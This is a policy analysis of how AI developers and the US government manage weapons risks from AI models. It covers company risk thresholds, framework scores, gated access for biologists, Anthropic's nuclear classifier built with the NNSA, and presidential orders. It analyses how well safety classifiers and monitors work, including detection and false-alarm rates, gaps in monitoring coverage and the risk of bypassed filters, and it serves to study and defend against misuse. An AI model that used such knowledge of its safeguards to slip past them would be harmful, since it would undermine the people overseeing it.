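Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this. Nobody outside the company had found the problem in eleven months, and the reassurance about misuse relies on a search the company ran with its own model. The episode also shows that a threshold guarantees little, because Anthropic had recognised the danger and chosen a sensible safeguard, but the safeguard wasn't on for a large group of users.

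### OpenAI's "High" rating

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework has two levels for biology and chemistry. A model is "High" if it gives a novice with basic relevant training meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021. It is "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process of making one without human intervention. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and also during development for a Critical one.

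On 17 July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated it as High, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It called the decision a precaution, as Anthropic had called its own two months earlier. OpenAI added systems that monitor conversations about biology, and it can suspend accounts. It treated GPT-5 the same way in August 2025, and did the same with the flagship models that followed into 2026.

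Like Anthropic, OpenAI makes the decisions internally. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. Outside biosecurity specialists and government evaluators have tested the models and their safeguards, but they have no vote in the decisions. OpenAI chooses what to report to the public in a system card.

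A rating that every flagship model receives soon tells readers little. It does not distinguish a model that might barely help a novice from one that is far more useful, and the threshold for the next level is much higher. By 2026, OpenAI's decisions about which customers could use its models were more informative. In April, *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (OpenAI, 2026) announced a model for biology and drug discovery that OpenAI offers only to organisations it has approved.

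### One model, seven thresholds

Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) have also published frameworks. All address much the same danger, but each defines it differently. Companies revise their frameworks often, so the table gives the date of each version.

| Threshold | Whose ability | Compared with what | For what harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 (July 2026) | People with a basic technical background | Not stated | Chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage |
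| Anthropic, CB-2 (July 2026) | A well-funded team with recent PhDs | The best AI models of 2023 | New weapons with effects like those of COVID-19 or worse |
| OpenAI, High (April 2025) | Novices with basic relevant training | Tools available in 2021 | Known biological or chemical threats |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Actors with low to medium resources | Reference scenarios | Additional expected CBRN harm on a severe scale |
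| Meta (February 2025) | Low-skilled to highly skilled people, depending on the weapon | Existing tools and resources | Known chemical and biological weapons of medium impact, and biological ones of high impact |
| Amazon (February 2025) | People who are not specialists | Other publicly available research or tools | Reliable production and use of a CBRN weapon |
| xAI (August 2025) | Not stated: xAI measures how often the model answers dangerous requests | None | More than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion of damage |

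Suppose a developer finishes a model that can coach a chemistry graduate through making a known chemical weapon that could kill 3,000 people. Almost no such graduate would succeed with the tools of 2021, but one in five would with the model. A rival's model, already on sale, gives nearly the same help. The new model gives specialists no additional help, and its filter refuses 98% of dangerous requests.

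This model is High under OpenAI's definition, which uses a 2021 baseline and so excludes the rival's product. It probably falls below Amazon's threshold, because Amazon compares models with publicly available tools, including the rival's product, and the new model adds little to that product. Meta also compares models with existing tools, which suggests the same result. Anthropic would have to decide whether 3,000 deaths are catastrophic, a word its policy reserves for the most severe harms, such as the destabilisation of global systems. The model is far from meeting CB-2. Google DeepMind's answer would depend on which scenarios the company had chosen and how much extra harm it expected. xAI would clear the model for release, because it answers one dangerous request in 50 and xAI's limit is one in 20.

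The choice of comparison probably matters most over time. If each developer compares its model with those already on the market, each release can add only a little risk to the one before, and models across the industry can become much more dangerous without any of them crossing a threshold. Comparing every model with what was available in a fixed year prevents this. The advantage of the moving comparison is that it measures what a company's own decision would change, since a model that adds nothing to what people already have does not make an attack more likely.

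xAI's approach has a different weakness. The company tests the filter and assumes the model has the ability that the filter is meant to block, so the results show little about what would happen if someone bypassed the filter or stole the weights.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

The most detailed comparison of these documents is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025). It scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them, what it does about them, and who is in charge. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%.

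The researchers also noted the best score any company had achieved on each criterion. A company that copied all of these best practices would score 54%.

| Area | Median score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies could copy methods from other industries without waiting for research. The median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was zero. Anthropic scored 75%, and only three other companies mentioned a comparable role. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and all scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. Thresholds tended to rely on words like "severe" without measurable definitions, and many companies wrote that they "may consider" drastic steps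 such as a pause.

The low totals need some caution because the study measures only what companies wrote down. A careful company with a thin document scores worse than a careless one with a thorough document. Scoring also involves judgement, and the researchers work at SaferAI, whose own model of risk management supplied the criteria. They acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Their comparison with best practice is more persuasive than the totals because it measures companies only against what some competitor has already promised. Anthropic's 34% is also for a policy that it replaced two months later. The new policy adds regular Risk Reports and terms for outside review but drops the general promise to pause, so it could score higher or lower.

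Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear reason. They recommend that companies publish logs of changes. Anthropic publishes one, and the dates given above for its amendments come from it.

The companies do some of this work together in the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that helped to pay for the Active Site trial. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. It publishes guidance on biological testing and has described what members' frameworks have in common, without scoring them. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats, worrying capabilities and weaknesses in their models. This could matter a good deal, since an attacker whom one company blocks can try another. The forum does not set a common threshold and can't make a member delay a release.

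### Companies as gatekeepers of biology

A filter strict enough to stop a weapon-maker also stops many scientists, because the two ask similar questions. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which researchers make by growing the pathogen they want to protect against. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash from AI researchers. Anthropic said that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

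In August it retrained the classifier after asking experts inside and outside the company for comments. In its own tests, the number of diverted biology questions fell by about 85%. Most of the benefit went to patients, students and doctors. Fable 5 still diverts questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists cannot use it for much of their work.

In June, HLTH (2026) reported that Anthropic was restricting Mythos 5 to selected biology researchers and members of Project Glasswing, its cybersecurity partnership. Professionals must apply to the company's Life Sciences Verification Program and be approved before they can use models with looser biological safeguards. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, describes the program as invitation-only. Anthropic says that it is working with the US government on access to its Mythos-class models for the life sciences,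 and that it had enrolled the first participants by August. When it released Fable 5.1 in September, the company expected to open enrolment to scientists soon, according to its *Made with Fable 5.1*.

OpenAI offers several routes to using its models for biology. Through OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, organisations can ask to use its mainline models if they describe themselves and their planned work. They apply separately for GPT-Rosalind, which OpenAI ranks among its most capable models in biology. Eligible organisations anywhere in the world have been able to do so since 11 September 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a plan for academic laboratories at US universities. OpenAI also has a free biodefence programme, which The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* says is for selected developers and government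 partners. For an earlier scheme, OpenAI judged institutions on criteria that included their biosafety and security controls. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

These schemes are sensible in principle because they let a company keep strict filters for the public without giving up the medical benefits. They also suit the problem of trained users, which tests on novices miss. But they amount to a private licensing system. A US laboratory that wants to keep a dangerous pathogen registers with a federal authority under published rules, but if it wants the best AI model for studying that pathogen, it applies to a company that also sells the model. Applying should be fairly easy for well-known institutions with compliance staff, but it will probably be much harder for a small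 laboratory in a poorer country or a scientist without an institution, even if their work is just as valuable.

### The argument over company control

The best argument for leaving these decisions to companies is that they know the most. They have the model months before anyone else, can test it without its safeguards, and see how people use it. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report (Anthropic, 2026) describes misuse, including biological cases, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases came from conversations that no government agency could read. But Hersman and Nelson point out that companies' knowledge is limited because the intelligence on who is trying to build weapons is classified.

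Companies can also act fast. Anthropic loosened the Fable 5 filter within two months of the launch, while the Active Site trial took more than a year. An official rule that named a particular test or filter could be out of date before it took effect. Because the developer runs the service, it can also block a user or withdraw a model the same day, but only while no one else has the model's weights.

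Anthropic also has a financial interest in biology. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, a Reuters report, describes the company's own biological laboratory and its plans for drug programmes. Anthropic had put the head of the drugmaker Novartis on its board and reportedly bought a biotechnology start-up for about $400 million in shares. It was also preparing a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, its head of life sciences, called biology by far the biggest opportunity to benefit the world and said that the company was "always balancing" this against the risk. He may well be sincere, but the people who decide how much biology a model may safely do work for a company that stands to earn a great deal from it.

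Commercial interest can favour caution. A disaster traced to Anthropic's product would be ruinous for the company, and it blocked nearly all biology in its flagship model, which annoyed paying customers. But most of the harm from a pandemic would fall on people who are not its customers, so even a company that weighed its own losses perfectly would take more risk than the public would want.

The other objection is that a company can rewrite its promises. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last five months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Some revisions tightened the policy, such as the one in April 2026 that let the trust demand an outside review. A policy that couldn't be changed would have kept its early mistakes. But a promise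 that a company can withdraw just when it becomes hard to keep offers little protection in the situation it was made for. Anthropic itself says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough.

Sputnik's *Anthropic Warns AI Could Potentially Be Used to Create Weapons* (2026), from the Russian state news agency, quotes the registration statement that Anthropic filed in October 2026 for its share sale. In it, the company warns that its most capable models have shown abilities that could give "meaningful assistance" to people seeking chemical or biological weapons, and that its safeguards could fail. US securities law makes a company liable for misleading statements in such a document, but a company can meet this duty to investors by disclosing the danger without reducing it.

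## Nuclear weapons: a filter built by Anthropic and a US government agency

Anthropic could hire biologists to test Claude's knowledge of pathogens, but it needed the government's help with nuclear weapons because US law forbids people who would recognise a dangerous answer from telling outsiders what makes it dangerous. In April 2024 the company began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency. The agency's specialists first tested Claude in secret, then helped Anthropic build a classifier that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into worrying and harmless ones.

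### Information that is secret from the start

The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, creates a category of secret information called Restricted Data. It includes all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons and on the production of the material inside them, unless the government has declassified it. Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them, but Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out alone. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Passing it on can be a serious crime if the person intends to harm the United States or has reason to believe that the disclosure will do so.

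Courts have never settled how far this rule binds people who had no access to government secrets. In 1979 the government won a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb whose author had relied on unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, so no appeals court ruled on the question.

The law makes it very hard for an AI company to test its own model's answers about weapon design. Marking them requires an accurate answer key, which is itself Restricted Data. A company would risk breaking the law if its own physicists wrote the key, and if it compiled one from public sources, it could not be sure which answers were correct. Telling a company that its model got something right confirms a secret. On the government's reading of the Act, a model might also produce Restricted Data by reasoning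 from public physics alone.

Biology has no equivalent law. Governments keep some information about old weapons programmes and current threats secret, but scientists publish most laboratory methods and most of what they learn about pathogens. Gryphon could therefore write its questions for Anthropic without official help, and Active Site could run its trial of novices openly.

However, openness makes it harder to decide which questions to block, as Anthropic found with its biology filter for Fable 5. In the nuclear field, hardly anyone outside a government laboratory has a good reason to ask how to design a warhead. Students, engineers, doctors and policy analysts have many other nuclear questions, but those are easier to tell apart from weapons work.

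### What each side contributed

Before the filter was built, NNSA staff tried to get dangerous information out of Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret computing environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed no frontier model had been used in such an environment before. The pilot ran until February 2025 and also covered the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Neither Anthropic nor the NNSA disclosed the findings.

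After a year of this, Anthropic and the NNSA began work on a safeguard. The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, from August 2025. The NNSA could not share its specialists' knowledge of weapons, so it drew up a list of warning signs that distinguish conversations about weapons development from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read, and they turned it into the classifier.

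Anthropic also had information to protect. It did not want to show a national security agency what its users had typed, so it tested the classifier on invented conversations. Starting from examples that the NNSA supplied, Anthropic generated test prompts, some worrying and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts their number at more than 300. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

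The agency thus had the most influence over what counts as a worrying conversation, and it evaluated the results. Anthropic built the classifier, ran it and chose how much of Claude's traffic to monitor. The company called the arrangement voluntary cooperation and mentioned no role for the NNSA in deciding whether to release a model.

### What the test figures mean

In the test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, and 96.2% of its labels overall were correct. It flagged none of the harmless prompts, which Anthropic took as a sign that it would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions.

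The figures are less reassuring on that point than they look. Every error was a harmful prompt that the classifier missed, so the mix of prompts follows from the three percentages. If *h* is the share of prompts that were harmful, then

5.2% × *h* = 100% − 96.2% = 3.8%, so *h* ≈ 73%.

Of the 300 prompts, about 220 were therefore harmful and 80 harmless. A classifier that raises no false alarms on 80 harmless prompts could still have a true false-alarm rate of almost 4%, at 95% confidence.

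Even a low rate of false alarms matters more in real use, where nearly all conversations are harmless, than in the test, where most were harmful. Suppose people have 100,000 conversations with Claude about nuclear subjects and 100 of those are worrying. The classifier would catch about 95 of them. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of the others, it would produce about 1,000 false alarms, and fewer than one flag in ten would be right.

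The test was probably also easier than real use. Anthropic acknowledged that its synthetic prompts were clear examples, whereas real conversations were "more complex and surprising". Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that the company used the synthetic prompts both to train and to test the classifier, which tends to raise test scores.

Once in use, the classifier raised false alarms when events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news. It flagged people who were only discussing the news. Anthropic has another tool that reviews several flagged conversations together, and this extra context was enough to clear these people. A second check like this makes a fairly high rate of false alarms tolerable, because a mistaken flag uses some computing time but does not cut off a student's answer.

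The classifier also flagged worrying prompts from some of Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was switched on. This is good evidence because nobody had designed those prompts to suit the classifier. But it was the only successful detection Anthropic described, and the company published no detection or false-alarm rates for real traffic. At that stage the classifier was an experimental addition that monitored only some conversations, and Anthropic did not say what percentage. If it monitored half of them, for example, it would catch at most about 47% of the worrying ones.

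### Is there anything to filter?

Heidy Khlaaf considers the project security theatre. She has a background in nuclear safety and is the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. According to the institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan*, she argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect.

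Her argument is convincing for details that exist only in classified files, but weaker for anything a capable reader could work out from public sources. In the 1960s, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, ran the Nth Country Experiment, in which a few young physicists without access to secrets tried to design a nuclear weapon from the open literature. Within about three years they had a design the laboratory considered credible. A model trained on the same literature might shorten such work.

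The experiment gives another reason to doubt that chatbots matter here. If physicists could get that far with a library, a lack of design knowledge is not what has kept most countries and every terrorist group from having a bomb. The main obstacle is the material, which a chatbot cannot supply, so chatbots probably help much less with nuclear weapons than with biological ones. States are the most likely to have the material, and a state with a secret weapons programme has good reason not to describe it to an American company.

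There are still two reasons to run the classifier. It looks for signs of weapons development in a conversation, so it can reveal that someone is trying to build a weapon even if Claude has no information that would help them. It also disrupts little legitimate work, because few legitimate users need weapon designs. A biology filter with equally small benefits would be much harder to justify, because it would disrupt more legitimate work.

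These replies do not address the problem of secrecy. Outsiders cannot see the list of warning signs, the test prompts or the results of the secret testing, so they cannot tell whether the NNSA found that Claude was dangerous, found nothing, or found something that Anthropic has since fixed. The only published figures come from Anthropic, which has an interest in a good result, and the agency that checked them helped build the classifier. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since a public list of warning signs would teach people how to avoid them. But specialists with security clearances who had no part in the project, for instance at Britain's nuclear weapons establishment, could repeat the test and publish a verdict without the details. Anthropic could also publish its rates for real traffic without revealing any nuclear secrets.

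### Dependence on one agency

Anthropic said that it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar safeguards with the NNSA. Its announcement named no company that had agreed to build them. A competitor would need more than a description of the method, because only the government can provide the valuable parts, which are the list of warning signs and the expert marking. Companies can study the unclassified parts of the problem by themselves, as Amazon's researchers did with the acquisition and smuggling of nuclear material.

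This arrangement lasts only as long as both sides want it to, and in early 2026 Anthropic and the government fell out over a separate matter. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or to fire weapons without human involvement. The Defense Department insisted on using it for any lawful purpose. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) cites a *Washington Post* report that the dispute reached a crisis over whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down an incoming missile in a hypothetical nuclear attack.

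On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave them six months to phase it out. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash* lists the State Department and the health department among those that began removing it at once, and notes that one of the Energy Department's laboratories had been trying out Claude for coding. On 4 March the Defense Department designated the company a supply chain risk, which bars the department and its contractors from using Anthropic's products in their operations, according to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (2026). An NNSA spokesperson told Salem that the Energy Department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology".

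It is unclear whether the nuclear partnership survived that review. The order concerned the use of Claude, and government specialists cannot test a model without using it. Other security work with Anthropic continued. The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA* relays a report from May that the White House chief of staff had approved continuing to supply Claude to the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency with no connection to the NNSA. In June a US official told the Associated Press that one of Anthropic's models had found weaknesses in classified government systems (*Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026). That same month the government barred foreigners from using the company's newest models, then lifted the restrictions after a dispute of several weeks, as CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration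 lifted restrictions* reports.

Anthropic's publications do not show whether it still tests its models for nuclear risks. The *System card* for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has a heading for radiological and nuclear risks. The *System card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, lists only chemical and biological evaluations in that part of its contents. This matches the company's rewritten policy, which has no nuclear threshold.

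Anthropic can keep running the classifier without the NNSA, but it would have trouble finding out whether a more capable model had begun to give dangerous answers or whether the warning signs needed updating. It could not replace the agency's specialists with a contractor, as it could in biology, because a contractor with the same knowledge would be under the same legal duty of secrecy.

### Radiological weapons

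A radiological weapon, or dirty bomb, scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Most of the relevant information is public and falls outside the born-secret rule, so companies can test for this risk themselves. Governments concentrate on controlling the material. Regulators license the radioactive sources that hospitals and industry use, and the NNSA has long helped owners secure them or switch to safer equipment.

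AI companies have done less about dirty bombs than about the other weapons. When the NNSA's testing of Claude became public in 2024, the agency spoke of both radiological and nuclear risks, but Anthropic's account of the classifier mentions only nuclear weapons. A classifier that clears conversations about nuclear medicine may be badly suited to detecting dirty bomb plans, since an attacker might look for radioactive material in medical equipment. The safety frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI set no threshold for radiological weapons, unlike those of Amazon and Google DeepMind.

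In March 2026 Anthropic advertised for a specialist with five years' experience of defence against chemical weapons or explosives and some knowledge of dirty bombs, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic caută un expert în arme*, a Romanian report relaying the BBC. The report adds that some experts dislike this approach because it gives AI systems information about weapons, even if the companies instruct the systems not to use it.

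Giving radiological attacks low priority is defensible if companies care only about catastrophes, but less so if they care about where AI advice makes a difference, because the Amazon trial found material uplift only for those attacks.

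## US presidential orders on AI and weapons, 2023 to 2026

In October 2023 Joe Biden required the developers of the largest models to report what they knew about weapons risks. Donald Trump cancelled that requirement on his first day back in office, and in 2026 he asked companies to cooperate voluntarily, mainly on defending against hacking. Anthropic and the NNSA built their nuclear filter without a presidential order, but a later order on another subject put their partnership in doubt.

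An executive order is an instruction to federal agencies. It can put a duty on a private company only if Congress has already passed a law that allows it. Without such a law, a president has to rely on companies' cooperation or persuade Congress to pass one.

### What Biden's order required

Biden issued Executive Order 14110 three months after seven companies promised him that they would test their models. Its main demands on industry applied to "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that perform very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. One of the order's examples was a model "substantially lowering the barrier of entry" for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use a CBRN weapon. The other two were a model that helps with powerful cyberattacks and one that can evade human control.

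The definition covered all four kinds of weapon, unlike the current thresholds of Anthropic and OpenAI. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards, which was sensible because someone might bypass them. But the order did not specify how much help was "substantial" or what to compare it with, so two honest developers could have interpreted it differently.

Nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists, so the order used computing power as a stand-in until the Commerce Department could set better criteria. A model fell under the reporting duty if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, the limit was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Suppose a developer had 1,000 of the leading AI chips of the time, each performing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.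 It would reach the biological limit in

10²³ ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 250,000 seconds,

or about three days. Reaching the general limit would take the same chips about eight years.

The lower limit made sense because biological design tools are far smaller than chatbots. ESM3, a protein model that the start-up EvolutionaryScale announced in June 2024, took about 10²⁴ operations to train, ten times the biological limit but a hundredth of the general one. Computing power is still a crude measure of danger. A chatbot just under the limit may be more capable in virology than a larger one trained on other material. The order had no lower limit for models trained on chemical data. Developers also keep getting more capability from the same amount of computing, so models below a fixed limit can do more each year.

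Companies above the limits had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected their models' weights, and how the models had performed in red-teaming. Until the standards agency NIST published guidance on red-teaming, the reports had to include the results of any test a company had run on whether its model made it easier for non-state groups to develop, acquire or use biological weapons.

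The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government demand information from industry. Anyone who wilfully refuses can be fined up to $10,000 or imprisoned for up to a year. The White House announced in January 2024 that the department had begun to use this power. That September the department proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly, but never completed it.

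This was the only time in these years that a president put a general legal duty on AI developers over weapons risk. The order required companies to report test results but did not clearly require them to run the tests, and a company with alarming results could report them and release the model the same day. But officials would have learned of a worrying result even if the company had left it out of its system card.

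### The Homeland Security report

The order also gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to study how AI might help people make CBRN weapons and how it might help counter them. The department was to consult AI companies, academics and outside testers, and to recommend how the government should oversee AI models that might help people make these weapons. Its office for countering weapons of mass destruction delivered the report in April 2024, and the department published it in June.

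The report concluded that AI could, over time, change how people carry out CBRN attacks, who is able to attempt them and how likely they are to succeed. It predicted lower barriers for attackers at every level of skill. It also warned that weaknesses in existing US rules on biological and chemical security could combine with AI to make deliberate attacks and dangerous accidents more likely. On that view, better control of laboratories and materials would reduce the danger from AI even if no company changed its model.

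The report was cautious about oversight. The order had invited proposals for required safety evaluations, but the department mostly recommended guidance, consultation and better practice by developers. Its caution was partly excusable because there was little evidence beyond Gryphon's small study on paper, and the first large laboratory trial was a year away. A strict limit would have been hard to defend, but the government could have required companies to produce better evidence.

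The order required the Defense Department to commission a second study, from the National Academies. The study came out in March 2025, after Trump had revoked the order, and found that available tools could not design a new virus. By September, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute had reported working viruses designed with AI, though these infect only bacteria. Official assessments in this field can go out of date within months, which is an argument for an ongoing reporting requirement rather than a single study.

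### Revocation and the Action Plan

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Republicans had promised this in their 2024 platform, which called the order dangerous and a hindrance to innovation. That was an exaggeration for the weapons provisions, which required a few rich companies to hand over information they mostly had already. But the order also contained well over a hundred tasks on subjects from discrimination to immigration, and Trump cancelled all of it, including the parts on weapons.

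The companies kept their own frameworks, and their voluntary testing agreements with the Commerce Department continued. The government lost its general authority to require companies to share test results.

Trump's own programme, the US federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), followed in July and applies mainly to the government, not the private sector. It acknowledges that AI could give malicious people new ways to make pathogens. Its main remedy is to require institutions that receive federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. It also recommends that the Commerce Department's testing centre work with developers to evaluate AI models for national security risks, including CBRN weapons and explosives.

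There is a good case for this emphasis, because an attacker who has learned from a chatbot how to make a weapon still needs the materials, and a DNA supplier can refuse an order whichever model the customer used. The approach does much less against chemical weapons or pathogens that people can obtain without ordering DNA. Controls outside the model are more important because the plan also encouraged developers to release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

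### Executive Order 14409 and the secret threshold

In June 2026 Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which again addressed how the government should examine new models. Most of the order, printed in full in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns the defence of computer systems. One section gave several departments until 1 August to develop a classified method for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence agency, then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

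The same section called for a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If the model does, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and could work with officials to choose those partners.

| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
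|---|---|---|
| Abilities covered | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, evading human control | Cyberattacks |
| How a model qualifies | Published definition and computing limits | Classified tests and threshold |
| Who sets the criteria | Commerce Department | Director of the NSA |
| What companies do | Report plans, security measures and test results | May offer access before release |
| Legal force | Duty under the Defense Production Act | None |

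The 30 days are a maximum, so a company could offer two days and still meet the order's wording. The order also sets no consequences for what officials find, so a company told that its model is a covered frontier model can hand it over for a month and then release it with whatever safeguards it chooses. The section does not authorise compulsory licensing or advance approval of new models. The government therefore makes the first two of the four decisions, for cyber abilities only, and the company decides on safeguards and release.

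The Congressional Research Service briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies several ways the framework could fall short. Large developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the danger. Companies that join may also face detailed questions about their training data and model design, which gives them a reason to stay out. The order provided no new money, so agencies must pay for the work from existing budgets.

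The word "voluntary" needs some qualification. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities, apparently as part of the June dispute over foreign users. The ban on licensing limits only what officials may do under that section of the order, so they keep their powers under other laws. A company deciding whether to offer its model for review would probably consider this.

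### Why only cyberattacks?

Trump's order gives no reason for leaving out chemical and biological abilities. It refers to an "America First cybersecurity effort" and to protecting American systems and inventions. The Congressional Research Service sees a broader shift in focus since Biden's order, from the safety of AI itself to security against threats such as cyberattacks.

One plausible practical reason is that hackers target the government itself. Another is that the NSA can test hacking directly, within days, by letting a model attack a practice network. Nobody can test as directly whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen. Active Site's laboratory work alone took eight weeks, nearly twice the longest review the order allows.

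The plan for early access also suits software better than biology. A hospital or bank that gets a powerful model before attackers do can use it to find and repair weaknesses in its software. Partners could not complete any comparable biological repair in a month. This is a reason to design a different review for biology, but it does not explain why there is none.

The choice of officials also shows that the drafters gave little thought to biology. The order gives roles to the Treasury, the Defense Department (which it calls the Department of War), the NSA, the federal cybersecurity agency and the White House's cyber and science advisers, with NIST in a consulting role. It does not name the health department or the Energy Department, whose nuclear agency had helped build Anthropic's filter. Homeland Security had written the CBRN report two years earlier, but it takes part only through its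 cybersecurity agency. Other agencies may join "as appropriate". The order's instructions to prosecutors likewise list the laws against identity fraud, hacking and wire fraud. Federal laws against biological and chemical weapons remain in force, but they punish people who use a model to make a weapon and give developers little guidance before release.

A week later, Anthropic reported on Mythos 5's abilities in chemistry and biology. The order included no process for the government to decide whether those abilities were too dangerous.

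### One official as standard-setter and judge

Mingyan Liu makes the most specific criticism of the order in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026). Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, while no outside expert is in a position to catch mistakes. The public cannot see the definition of a covered frontier model, and the order has no criteria for choosing trusted partners, who get early access to the most advanced technology.

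She proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory or MITRE's centre for national security, as assessors between the developers and the agencies. The centres have secure buildings and cleared staff, and their contracts limit outside work, so they do not depend on AI companies for money. Government officials would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish the qualifications for trusted partners.

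Other regulators, such as the Food and Drug Administration, also write the standards they apply, but the FDA publishes its criteria, and a drugmaker that disagrees can appeal or sue. The greater problem with the NSA's role is secrecy. A company cannot check its own model against a classified threshold, and Congress and the public cannot tell whether the director has set it too high. Some secrecy is reasonable, as with the NNSA's list of warning signs, so cleared assessors would be a real improvement. However, Liu's candidates are independent mainly of the companies. They rely for much of their work on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

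The companies have the same double role under their own frameworks. Unlike the companies, an intelligence agency has no product to sell, but it may want to use the model. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum on giving national security staff broad access to the most advanced models, which makes the government a customer for the products it is examining.

Liu chose her centres for their work on AI and cybersecurity, so her proposal would not by itself extend the system to biology. The same method could work for biology, because the Energy Department's weapons laboratories are also federally funded research centres and have the relevant specialists.

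### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology executives signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers biological and chemical weapons again, this time in a promise by the companies. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, Trump ordered agencies the same day to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a definition within 60 days.

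Extracts from the accord in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) set out four promises. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats" and ensure that the models do not hack into systems. An internal team will check that these controls work, and an external auditor or evaluator will check them independently. A committee of independent board members will oversee all of this and ensure that the company fixes any problems. The signatories also agreed to meet to develop common standards, and accepted that it "may make sense" to put these steps into law later.

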